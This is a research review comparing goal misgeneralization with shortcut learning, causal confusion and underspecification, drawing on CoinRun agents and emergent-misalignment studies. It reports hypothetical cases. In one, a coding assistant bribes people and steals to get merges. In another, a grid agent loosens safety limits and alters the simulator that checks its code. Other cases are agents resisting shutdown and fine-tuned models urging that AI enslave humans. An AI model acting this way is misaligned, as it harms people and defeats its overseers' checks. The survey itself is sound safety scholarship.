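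Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal activity doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, no detector that relies on this activity could detect that the coin has moved, and it would be harder to argue that the agent is able to get the coin but pursues something else. However, the evidence is indirect. Asking near ledges worked so well that the controller may not have learned to use a weak trace of the coin, even if one was present. The researchers also examined only one layer, and an earlier one might contain information about the coin that the agent doesn't use.

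Plaut reports later CoinRun experiments by Czempin and colleagues in which, once the agent asked for help, the mentor kept control until the end of the level. Sophisticated detectors, including Deep SVDD and one based on an ensemble of networks, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. The two best methods were simple. One asked for help when even the agent's most likely move had a low probability. The other, which Plaut calls the heuristic, asked with a fixed probability at every step.

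The heuristic follows the same rule as the random baseline in the 2024 paper. It ignores what the agent sees, but the longer a level lasts, the more likely the agent is to have asked for help. With a 1% chance of asking at each step, the chance of having asked is 39% after 50 steps and 87% after 200. Agents that miss the coin therefore get more help, because they keep going, while agents that get it finish the level. The new arrangement probably also explains why uncertainty about the next move became a useful signal, since a request at the far wall is less of a problem if the mentor can then go back for the coin.

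Plaut notes that the heuristic works only because going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall killed the agent, asking for help after reaching it would be useless. Plaut and colleagues also proved that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, even when some mistakes are irreparable. But the proof assumes that the agent can measure how unfamiliar a situation is, which the agent in CoinRun failed to do.

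Plaut proposes that these results arose because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those in most research on detectors. This explanation concerns the picture rather than the agent's goal, so it could apply to shortcuts too. For example, a detector might also overlook the small metal token that the pneumonia program used to recognize a hospital. Wrong goals could still be harder to detect than shortcuts, but testing this would require comparing an agent and a classifier on equally subtle changes.

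### Keeping several explanations

A learner that keeps several explanations of its training data can also find out where they disagree. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) applies this idea to classifiers with several outputs, called *heads*. The heads are all trained to label the original examples correctly but to disagree about unlabeled examples from the new conditions. One head might learn to recognize cows and another grass. Someone then labels a few pictures on which the heads disagree, such as a cow on a beach, and keeps the head that gets them right. The paper includes cases in which the misleading feature fits every training label, as the end of the level did in CoinRun.

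The method needs unlabeled examples from the new conditions, and forcing the heads to disagree does not ensure that one of them will follow the feature the designers intended. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) studies how the learning algorithm and its inductive bias affect such methods.

Shah and colleagues propose something similar for goal misgeneralization. A system would represent all the functions that do well in training and defer to a human wherever they disagree. They warn that a system that required unanimous agreement might ask far too often, and that other ways of combining the functions depend heavily on how plausible each one seemed at the start. The idea is easy to apply to Alice's flights. An assistant could keep both sets of weights, detect that they rank a direct day flight and a direct night flight differently, and ask her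 which she prefers.

The members of an ordinary ensemble may not disagree in the way this proposal requires. CoinRun agents with different random seeds all ran to the end, so the members of an ensemble may well agree as they pass the coin. This may partly explain why the ensemble did poorly in the experiments Plaut reports, and it is why methods such as *Diversify and Disambiguate* train for disagreement directly.

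It is less clear what an agent's explanations should disagree about. Two classifiers really disagree if they give a picture different labels, but agents that make different moves may be taking different routes to the same coin. Training them to move differently could therefore produce new routes but no new goal. Requiring disagreement about which outcomes deserve a reward avoids this problem.

The closest test on an agent takes this approach. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* describes ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). After ordinary training, the agent continued to learn in levels with the coin in new places, but without reward. ACE compared the new levels with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions. One extra bit of information then determined which was correct. The resulting agent went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. A more cautious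 version maximized the average of the two candidates without using the extra bit.

This closely follows the two stages of *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Like that method, ACE needs data from the new conditions and a small amount of outside information. It differs mainly in choosing between rewards instead of classifiers. But this is only one method in one game, where the two candidate rewards were easy to tell apart once the coin had moved.

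### Which remedies need a goal?

Most of these remedies carry over, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Remedy | Evidence from agents | Does someone have to state a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| More varied data | Strong when researchers know what to vary | No, a correct reward is enough |
| Training on the worst cases | Good in gridworlds, but dependent on accurate estimates of regret | No, a correct reward is enough |
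| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Weak, with simple rules doing best in CoinRun | No, but a mentor has to know what to do |
| Keeping several explanations | One test in CoinRun | Yes, if the explanations are candidate rewards |

For the methods in the first two rows, the designers already have a reward function that is correct in every level, so they don't have to describe what the agent has learned instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the proxy goal to explain why ordinary training fails, but their adversary only needs a measure of how much reward the agent has lost. The first view's vocabulary is enough to describe these methods.

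Candidate rewards are different because they are explicit hypotheses about what the agent should pursue. Instructions in words also state a goal. Nait El Barj and Sautory told GPT-4 what the mouse was meant to do, which the mazes alone would not have shown, and it could then recognize the problem with the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also mention Giulio Starace's attempt to influence an agent's inductive bias by describing its task in ordinary language.

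Shah and colleagues suggest further remedies for systems that know their behavior is unwanted and hide it. Researchers might look for that knowledge inside the network or train another model to expose it, but Shah and colleagues did not test either approach. A classifier that detects snow instead of wolves has no such knowledge, so these proposals have the least in common with remedies for shortcuts.

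## Is a competent failure more harmful, and does it persist in more capable systems?

Most remedies work without a description of the agent's goal, so the practical case for giving goal misgeneralization its own name rests mainly on how harmful it can be. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states", whereas an agent that has lost its abilities can only cause accidents. The agent that followed the anti-expert is a small example of this harm, since it lost more points than it would have by moving randomly.

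*Goal Misgeneralization* illustrates the argument with an imaginary coding assistant. Programmers accept its work by clicking a "merge" button, and it learns to pursue the clicks instead of useful software. For a long time both goals lead to the same behavior, since useful software is the best way to get clicks. Once the assistant is skilled enough, it steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. If it had instead become bad at programming, it would have produced code that nobody merged. Shah and colleagues consider the story quite implausible as written, but know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

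### A goal that leaves something out

Langosco and colleagues base the claim about arbitrarily bad states on a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The theorem concerns a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. For example, the designers of a recommendation system may care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, varied content and community well-being, but give the system a goal that covers only the first two. The person wants more of every attribute, but resources are limited, and each attribute has a lowest possible value.

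If the robot's optimization settles in a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its lowest value there. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of those attributes a little, use the freed resources for something in its goal, and score better.

How bad this is depends on how low the neglected attribute can go. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. The total value is x + y, and resources limit the possible states to those where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. The lowest possible beauty in the example is 0. The table adds two lower limits and shows the result when a robot maximizes happiness alone.

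| Lowest possible beauty | Final happiness | Final beauty | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −100 | −95.68 |

Between the first row and the last, the robot gains 0.07 of happiness and loses 100 of beauty. It makes this trade because its goal does not include beauty.

The general condition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that, for every level of utility u, the set of states that the resources allow and that are worth at least u is *compact*. Roughly, this means that going too far in any direction either exceeds the resources or makes the world worse than u. Under this condition, optimizing any incomplete goal eventually pushes utility down to u or below, provided that the lowest value of a missing attribute is low enough. One reviewer, in NeurIPS's reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), wrote in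 summary that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. Much of the conclusion therefore depends on assuming that such a region exists.

The theorem also assumes that the robot optimizes its goal completely and that nobody changes the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can benefit if the robot doesn't change the attributes missing from its goal, or if the person keeps updating the goal and the robot neither wastes resources nor changes the world too quickly.

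Neth objects that the condition can hold without the robot doing any harm. With a lowest beauty of 0, for example, a world that starts with 2 of each attribute improves from 4 to 4.25. Neth also objects that the condition excludes every utility function that limits how bad things can get. Neth proposes a more modest condition, that some missing attribute is above its minimum today and that any world with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today's. A world that starts with 3 of each attribute meets this condition, and its total falls from 6 to 4.25. The conclusion is now only that complete optimization ends up worse than doing nothing, but it is much easier to believe.

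Both versions are about a goal that someone gives the robot, so they are theorems about faulty rewards. A goal that an agent learned by mistake could leave out the same things, and the same mathematics would then apply, but only if the agent kept optimizing that goal. The agents in the experiments provide little evidence of this. The CoinRun agent has nothing more to gain once it reaches the end of the level. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied doesn't consistently pursue one target.

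### Is incompetence safe?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers only half of the comparison, because it does not address incompetent agents. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent that acts without any information about the world or its designers' wishes with one that understands the world perfectly but optimizes an arbitrary goal. An untrained humanoid robot, an example of the first kind, will probably just fall over, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the whole world. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, which lies between the performance levels of these two kinds of agent.

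They prove that a very capable agent can stay above the threshold only if its goal contains a lot of information about what the designers want:

I ≥ D(V, ε) / p.

Here I is the information, in bits, that the agent's goal contains about the true goal. The number ε is slightly above the value of optimizing an arbitrary goal, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are. The number p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taken for the outcome where that chance is highest. Suppose V is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, which makes D about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the goal has to contain at least 2.3 million bits about the designers' wishes. The requirement is so large because most safe outcomes turn out to be impossible, so the goal has to identify many alternatives.

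The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, which is unrealistic. A second version allows the agent to generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An incompetent agent would struggle to get even one change accepted. A very capable agent rewarded for reducing outages might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator that tests its code.

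Incompetence is harmless here because other people control the grid and check the agent's work. Incompetence is much less safe when a system already controls something dangerous. A car that steers randomly will soon hit something, and the network that brakes only when the dashboard light is on could kill a pedestrian without pursuing any goal.

Ordinary shortcuts can do serious harm in medicine too. Suppose hospitals use a classifier to screen a million people, 1% of whom have a disease, and a shortcut like the metal token makes it miss an extra tenth of the cases. A thousand more sick people would then wrongly get a clean result. We can recognize this harm without attributing a goal to the classifier.

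A defender of the severity argument could reply that the number of patients limits this harm and that doctors can stop using the classifier, whereas a capable agent with a wrong goal might prevent its operators from shutting it down, as Langosco and colleagues warn. That is reasonable, but it makes the argument about the worst possible case rather than which failure does more harm now.

The argument also doesn't separate goal misgeneralization from faulty rewards, since an agent can competently pursue either kind of wrong goal. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers often train a system with reinforcement learning and then deploy it with its parameters frozen, so it no longer explicitly optimizes a reward. They leave the question of when such a system is safe to future work, but frozen systems are the most important case for goal misgeneralization.

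### Does scale cure causal confusion?

Competent failures might become rarer as systems improve, even if they also become more dangerous. Shah and colleagues note that larger models and more training data often make systems more robust, and they call for research on how goal misgeneralization changes with scale.

Some alignment researchers argued in 2022 that scale doesn't necessarily fix causal confusion in models that are trained to predict a fixed dataset, such as text, and then used to make decisions. Suppose people wearing shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time when it is sunny and 25% of the time when it isn't, and the model can see the shorts but not the weather. In a town where 90% of the people in shorts appear on sunny days, someone in shorts buys ice cream with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25, or about 84%. In a town where only 20% of them do, the probability is 38%. A model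 trained on equal numbers of people in shorts from both towns will estimate about 61%, which is wrong in both, and more data from the same towns will only make that estimate more precise.

The error is worse if someone uses the model to sell ice cream. Handing out free shorts won't change the weather, so it won't make people want ice cream, although the model might predict that it would.

One objection is that a large model could infer the weather from other clues, such as sunscreen. Another is that text is full of causal explanations. People learn most of their science from books rather than from their own experiments, and a language model could do the same. Defenders of the argument reply that a model can guess at a hidden cause but can't confirm the guess from a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning weakens this reply, but only where a model's actions can distinguish between the possible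 causes, which they couldn't in CoinRun.

A commenter made a different objection, that causal confusion is much more a problem of capability than of alignment. A system that is wrong about what causes what will do its job badly, so developers have a strong reason to fix it. The researchers partly agreed, saying that a system with general human-level intelligence would, almost by definition, not be causally confused, but that their main claim was that scaling might not produce such a system.

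I think the commenter's claim holds for confusion about the world but not for confusion about the reward. A false belief about the weather makes plans fail, so further training will tend to correct it. Confusing the coin with the end of the level doesn't reduce reward during training, so training will not tend to correct it. Better causal knowledge could later remove the confusion and still leave the wrong goal in place. For example, the imaginary assistant that schedules Alice's social life knows that she prefers a video call and still books a restaurant.

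### A more helpful model with worse answers

Shah and colleagues also discuss a possible real case, which shows how better training can increase harm. Someone asked two language models how to steal from a grocery store. GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, gave no useful answer and continued with a list of other questions, such as how to get away with murder. InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed, usable advice on shoplifting.

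This would be goal misgeneralization if InstructGPT was trained mostly on innocent questions and learned to be informative whatever the topic. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness. They may have preferred informative answers even when the question was harmful, in which case the feedback was faulty. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings had been inconsistent, so Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

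### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

Later work on language models provided stronger evidence that a coherent failure can grow with capability. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in 2025 and call *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to someone tired of her husband. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

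The insecure code alone doesn't explain the effect, because a model trained on examples in which users explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, didn't misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers matters. They also produced the effect with number sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In that experiment, the effect was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data.

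In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the effect reached about 50% in GPT-4.1, the newest model tested. The supplement reports almost none in GPT-4o-mini and very little in GPT-3.5, and it cites other studies that found more in larger open models than in smaller ones. Its best current explanation is that a model infers a malicious intention from the training data and applies it elsewhere. That would be surprisingly advanced reasoning for a weak model. These models differ in more than size, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the trend may not continue. But these results contradict the idea that better models always generalize more as their designers want.

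Betley and colleagues mention only one of the four names, goal misgeneralization, and only as a contrast. They describe emergent misalignment as "diffuse, non-goal-directed" harmful behavior and consider it a qualitatively different kind of failure. The definitions support this distinction. Shah and colleagues' test would require the model to be close to perfect at causing harm, and a model that gives a harmful answer one time in five isn't. The feedback was also bad by any ordinary standard, since it taught the model to give users unsafe code without warning them.

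This is awkward for the second view. The model stays capable, since the researchers excluded incoherent answers from the count. More capable models also misbehave more. Yet no particular goal predicts what the model will do. A failure can therefore be competent, harmful and worse in more capable models without being goal misgeneralization.

### Why models learn the broad solution

Underspecification at first seems to fit better, because the coding examples are compatible both with a model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves well and with one that is malicious in general. We still need an explanation for why training so often produces the malicious model.

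One answer is that the broad solution is easier to learn. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to a single task. According to a blog post, Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), separate training runs in their experiments arrived at the same internal representation of general misalignment, and this solution had a lower training error than the narrow one and withstood disturbances better. If so, the choice of solution was no more arbitrary here than it was for the CoinRun agents.

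Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for alternatives, but found no strong run that fit the narrow data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They could also use a model's internal activity on particular questions before the narrow training to predict how well it would behave on those questions afterwards. Much of the pattern therefore seems to come from what the model had already learned, which is a form of inductive bias.

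*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a possible mechanism. It reports patterns of internal activity that correspond to misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" that was particularly effective at controlling the misbehavior. A model trained on a lot of fiction and online argument presumably represents such characters already. Training on bad code might then only need to activate one, whereas the model would have to learn an additional distinction to be malicious only in code. The paper also reports that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data could reverse the misbehavior.

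Later work casts doubt on how complete or meaningful such reversals are. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but the researchers traced most of this to a difference in answer length. After they removed that difference, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery. The paper concludes that the effect is more brittle than earlier work implied and may partly reflect superficial properties of the data.

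*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three remedies, including mixing harmless data into the training and training further on harmless data afterwards. All three could produce models that did well on standard tests, but misbehavior could remain and appear only when the context contained certain cues. Similarly, the models that Barzdukas and colleagues trained refused questions only under one label.

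These researchers mostly explain their results in terms other than the four names, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Work | Explanation its researchers emphasize | Closest of the four names |
|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | An inferred malicious intention | Underspecification, because the code examples don't determine behavior elsewhere |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | A misaligned persona | Goal misgeneralization, but only if a persona counts as a goal |
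| Zhang and colleagues | Training dynamics, prior learning and data | Underspecification, with inductive bias deciding the result |
| *An Emergent Mirage* | Superficial features such as answer length | Shortcut learning |
| *Conditional misalignment* | Cues in the context | Underspecification, because models that pass the same tests can behave differently in use |

Even telling a harmful model from a broken one is still difficult. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the usual tests for emergent misalignment can confuse it with a loss of capability. Betley and colleagues mention one such case, where training on incorrect answers written by people caused broad misalignment that was strongly correlated with incoherence. Domingues and colleagues therefore measured eight kinds of misbehavior separately, in eight models and with 13 sets of training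 data. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often behaved very differently, so a single rate can't show which failures become more common as models improve.

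## How the papers on each side cite one another

The main papers on goal misgeneralization cite at least some of the older work on similar failures. They also distinguish between two kinds of failure, and that distinction was in circulation before the founding papers on causal confusion, shortcut learning and underspecification appeared. The papers therefore don't support the idea that the terms overlap because alignment researchers named a failure without knowing that others had already described it.

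### From "malign failures" to "goal misgeneralization"

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the distinction to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who separated *benign* from *malign* failures in 2018. A failure is benign if a system performs poorly in a situation it can't handle, and malign if the system still acts competently but towards an unintended goal. Christiano thought researchers might be able to guarantee that AI systems never fail catastrophically if they concentrated on malign failures. He argued that a system can act intelligently only through parts that training has exercised, and that these parts must also do something on the training data, which gives researchers a chance to find them there.

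Christiano admitted that the line between the two is not always sharp. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches for the strategy that best satisfies the prediction. A slightly wrong prediction looks like ordinary incompetence, but the search turns it into a strategy that works against the person. One remedy he considered, training systems on inputs chosen to make them fail, came from mainstream research on adversarial examples. So alignment researchers were already reading mainstream work on robustness.

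De Haan and colleagues posted their paper on causal confusion in May 2019. The next month, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimization" for cases where a trained model is itself an optimizer. Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors, then published an idea that had been left out of that paper. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposed measuring a system's robustness along two dimensions, capabilities and alignment. In new conditions, a system might break, or it might competently achieve an objective that differs from the one it was trained on.

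Mikulik concluded that more robustness is not always better. If a system's objective won't carry over to new situations, its designers might prefer it to become totally confused there. He also acknowledged that although researchers can measure ordinary robustness by how much performance drops in new conditions, they had no obvious way to measure the two dimensions separately.

Commenters on *2-D Robustness* soon had trouble separating a wrong goal from a missing ability. One asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also a failure of the objective. Someone offered a mistake by an image classifier, and the first commenter asked why that wasn't a failure of the objective "classify pandas accurately". Another suggested robots that plan by searching through possible movements, which often do badly in new surroundings because the search can't find a good plan. Another proposal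 was to infer a reward function from a system's behavior in new conditions, then count the steps needed to train a new system from scratch to do equally well by that reward. The count would measure how much competence the original system had kept, regardless of its goal.

Langosco and colleagues write that Hubinger and Mikulik were "perhaps the first" to make the distinction explicit. Christiano seems to have done so about a year earlier, since Mikulik himself matches the two failures he describes to Christiano's benign and malign ones. Langosco and colleagues also mention the *reward-result gap*, Leike and colleagues' 2018 name for the difference between what a model was trained to optimize and what it appears to optimize.

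The previous name for goal misgeneralization was *objective robustness failure*, which Hubinger used in a November 2020 post. That same month, Geirhos and colleagues published their paper in a journal, and D'Amour and colleagues posted theirs. The CoinRun results first appeared in 2021, under Hubinger's term.

| Year | Terms from alignment research | Terms from mainstream machine learning |
|---|---|---|
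| 2018 | Malign failure, reward-result gap | |
| 2019 | Mesa-optimization | Causal confusion |
| 2020 | Objective robustness failure | Shortcut learning, underspecification |
| 2022 | Goal misgeneralization | |

The dates make it unlikely that alignment researchers took a finished concept from the 2020 papers and relabeled it. But this doesn't mean alignment researchers were the first to discover the phenomenon as a whole. Geirhos and colleagues were collecting older names, and people had long known that a system can be right for the wrong reason.

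### Why the name changed

By 2021, alignment researchers had two ways of thinking about these failures. The concern in the *objective-focused* approach was that the model might internally run a search guided by an explicit objective of its own. The concern in the *generalization-focused* approach was what the model does outside its training conditions. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a post from July 2021, proposed a version of the objective-focused approach in which it was enough for the designers to choose a good training objective (*outer alignment*) and for the model's own objective to match it (*inner alignment*). This version no longer needed objective robustness as a separate idea, and the post suggested that the idea fitted better into the generalization-focused approach.

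Rohin Shah, the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, proposed the new term, and Langosco and colleagues thank him for it. They give two reasons for adopting it: readers might otherwise have mistaken the problem for reward misspecification, and a single phenomenon would have gone by two terms. The old term, "objective robustness failure", could sound like a faulty reward, because "objective" can also mean the reward that the designers write.

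The second reason involves two terms that Langosco and colleagues had in mind, both from alignment research. Neither was "shortcut learning", the term that some say "goal misgeneralization" duplicates.

In a footnote, they also explain why they avoid the term "misaligned mesa-optimization", which might be equivalent under a broad enough definition. They wanted a term that emphasized the connection to out-of-distribution generalization and did not depend on a notion of optimization. The new name was therefore meant to bring the topic closer to mainstream machine learning, which counts against the suspicion that it was invented to set alignment research apart.

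Alignment researchers disagree about how goal misgeneralization relates to mesa-optimization. Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as a type of goal misgeneralization in which the model searches for ways to achieve an explicit objective. Langosco and colleagues call the two "distinct behaviors", because a goal can misgeneralize without mesa-optimization, and a mesa-optimizer can have the correct objective but pursue it by undesirable means.

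The papers also disagree about what *inner misalignment* means. Shah and colleagues distinguish what the designers want, the objective they use in training, and the objective that best describes the system's behavior. They call a gap between the first two specification gaming and a gap between the last two inner misalignment, which they treat as another name for goal misgeneralization. Maier and colleagues use "inner misalignment" more broadly, for any difference between the trained model and the best possible one under a correct objective. Their definition includes errors caused by a model being too small or training stopping early, which need not look like the pursuit of a goal.

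### Missing citations

The most significant omission is de Haan and colleagues' paper on causal confusion. Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues cite it, although it is about agents and appeared two years before the first CoinRun results. Shah and colleagues also don't cite Geirhos and colleagues.

Shah and colleagues were aware of the phenomenon, although they do not cite the paper in which Geirhos and colleagues gathered cases of it under the name of shortcut learning. Their appendix on image classifiers cites the original studies of the pneumonia program, the skin lesions, and the wolves and huskies, and they describe these cases as spurious correlations. The pneumonia program is also one of the main examples in the paper by Geirhos and colleagues.

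Leaving out causal confusion matters more, because the idea would have offered an explanation for the CoinRun agent's behavior. Langosco and colleagues came close to it when they suggested that certain methods from mainstream research might help a model "learn the true cause of the reward it receives". They would probably have cited the paper by de Haan and colleagues there if they had known it, so alignment researchers may have partly rediscovered an older idea.

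Langosco and colleagues also claim priority, writing that goal misgeneralization "has not been the focus of any previous academic work". The claim has to be limited to academic work because they credit earlier blog posts, dating back to 2016. It holds up fairly well against the papers they don't cite. Most of the imitators that de Haan and colleagues trained performed badly and did not seem to pursue another goal. Geirhos and colleagues did describe networks that generalize well in an unintended direction, but this was one observation in a broad overview.

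Langosco and colleagues also make a claim that is harder to defend, that earlier research on generalization largely failed to distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of capability. This is true of most experiments, which reported only a drop in performance, but it is less fair to Geirhos and colleagues, who insisted that a network using a shortcut has not simply failed to generalize.

### Citations in passing

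Shah and colleagues cite D'Amour and colleagues once, in a sentence that places goal misgeneralization among the broader problems of robustness and lists underspecification, distributional shift and spurious correlations as ways of describing them. Underspecification is more important to the paper than this citation suggests, because Shah and colleagues use the idea to distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming. They say that the feedback was not incorrect but "underspecified", because several goals were consistent with it.

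Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the comparison with shortcut learning just as briefly, in one sentence that cites Geirhos and colleagues. They don't develop it into an argument.

The citation in Barzdukas and colleagues is more misleading. In their first paragraph, they cite Geirhos and colleagues for shortcut learning and group it with overfitting under "capability failures". They then contrast these failures with capable behavior that does not match what developers intended, citing Langosco and colleagues among others. But Geirhos and colleagues distinguished shortcuts from overfitting, because a model that has learned a shortcut still handles new examples of the familiar kind. A reader who knew the older paper only from this paragraph would think it described incompetent systems and would overestimate how much shortcut learning differs from goal misgeneralization.

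The experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues show that a model can stop answering questions it is able to answer. This result would be the same if the introduction had placed shortcut learning on the other side of the contrast.

Maier and colleagues use both vocabularies in a single explanation of misgeneralization, without asking whether the two differ. They cite *Goal Misgeneralization* as part of their support for the claim that such failures are common, and again for the claim that the failures will persist as models and datasets grow. The paper is weak evidence for either claim, because Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure and left the effect of scale to future work.

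### Borrowed explanations and methods

Other citations affect what a paper argues. Langosco and colleagues draw on Geirhos and colleagues to predict which proxies an agent will learn, and on D'Amour and colleagues to explain why the CoinRun levels allow an agent to learn a wrong goal. They compare goal misgeneralization to supervised models' reliance on unreliable features, and write that "both problems are a form of competent misgeneralization". This is close to the first view, and it appears in the introduction to the paper that supporters of the second view rely on most.

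Langosco and colleagues call the existing research on generalization "largely complementary" to theirs. As an example, they suggest *invariant prediction*, which they did not test. This method looks for a rule that holds across several training environments. Suppose the coin is usually on the right in one set of levels and usually on the left in another. Reaching the coin is linked to the reward in the same way in both sets, but reaching the right-hand end is not, so the method should favor the coin. In the original CoinRun training levels, however, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the method would have had nothing to compare.

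David Krueger, one of the paper's co-authors, had worked on invariant prediction, a topic in mainstream research on generalization. He joined the project after the first version was online. He proposed defining goal misgeneralization through agents and devices, and suggested the experiment that gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear.

Langosco and colleagues took the questions for their experiments from alignment research and many of their tools from research on reinforcement learning. Matthew Barnett had proposed Keys and Chests in a 2019 post on an alignment forum, and the maze with the cheese in the corner came from an idea of Hubinger's. Langosco and colleagues built both by modifying games from Procgen, a mainstream collection designed to test how well agents generalize. They did not use methods developed specifically to find or remove shortcuts.

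Similarly, Abdel Sadek and colleagues share an assumption about reliable rewards with researchers studying spurious correlations, but they took their regret-based training method from reinforcement learning.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* compares its results with older work in more detail. Brown and Young found that when an agent already valued one feature of a new goal object, it learned to value the others less. They point out that this resembles *gradient starvation*, which Pezeshki and colleagues described in 2021. In gradient starvation, an easy feature that reduces a network's error dominates the adjustments made in training, so the network learns little about other useful features. The comparison therefore links a finding about agents' goals to one proposed reason why networks take shortcuts.

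Brown and Young also connect their agents' general preference for shape over color to earlier studies that found the same preference in image classifiers. If a bias in the type of network explains both preferences, studying the classifiers could have partly predicted what the agents would pursue.

Brown and Young cite Geirhos and colleagues and de Haan and colleagues only in an appendix, for the observation that models often use shortcuts because they are easier than generalizing robustly. They add there that some studies suggest very long training can overcome such tendencies, in which case the ease of learning a feature and the order of an agent's earlier goals might matter less. They did not test this. They also did not use gradient starvation to make their predictions, so the older work helped them only to interpret their results.

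Trinh and colleagues went further by applying Deep SVDD, a mainstream detector of unusual inputs, to the CoinRun agent, a standard example of goal misgeneralization. But Deep SVDD was designed to find unfamiliar data of any kind, so even this experiment did not directly test a remedy for shortcuts.

### Citations in the other direction

Researchers who prefer the older terms also cite work on goal misgeneralization. Suau and colleagues cite Langosco and colleagues to explain what is new about their mazes, but they do not adopt the distinction between goals and capabilities.

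Work on learned rewards engages more closely with goal misgeneralization. Tien and colleagues define it to distinguish it from their own robots' failure, and Chen and colleagues present a wrong goal as a possible result of causal confusion. Both papers fit the newer concept into an account based on causes.

Delfosse and colleagues adopt the term "goal misgeneralization" but use it as a synonym for shortcut learning, so it no longer distinguishes an agent that has lost a skill from one that has kept it.

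Ramanauskas and Şimşek used the experiments themselves most thoroughly, training more than 1,000 agents to follow up the one with the yellow gem and the red line. They kept the name "goal misgeneralization", but their explanation, based on color channels, is the kind that a researcher studying shortcuts would look for.
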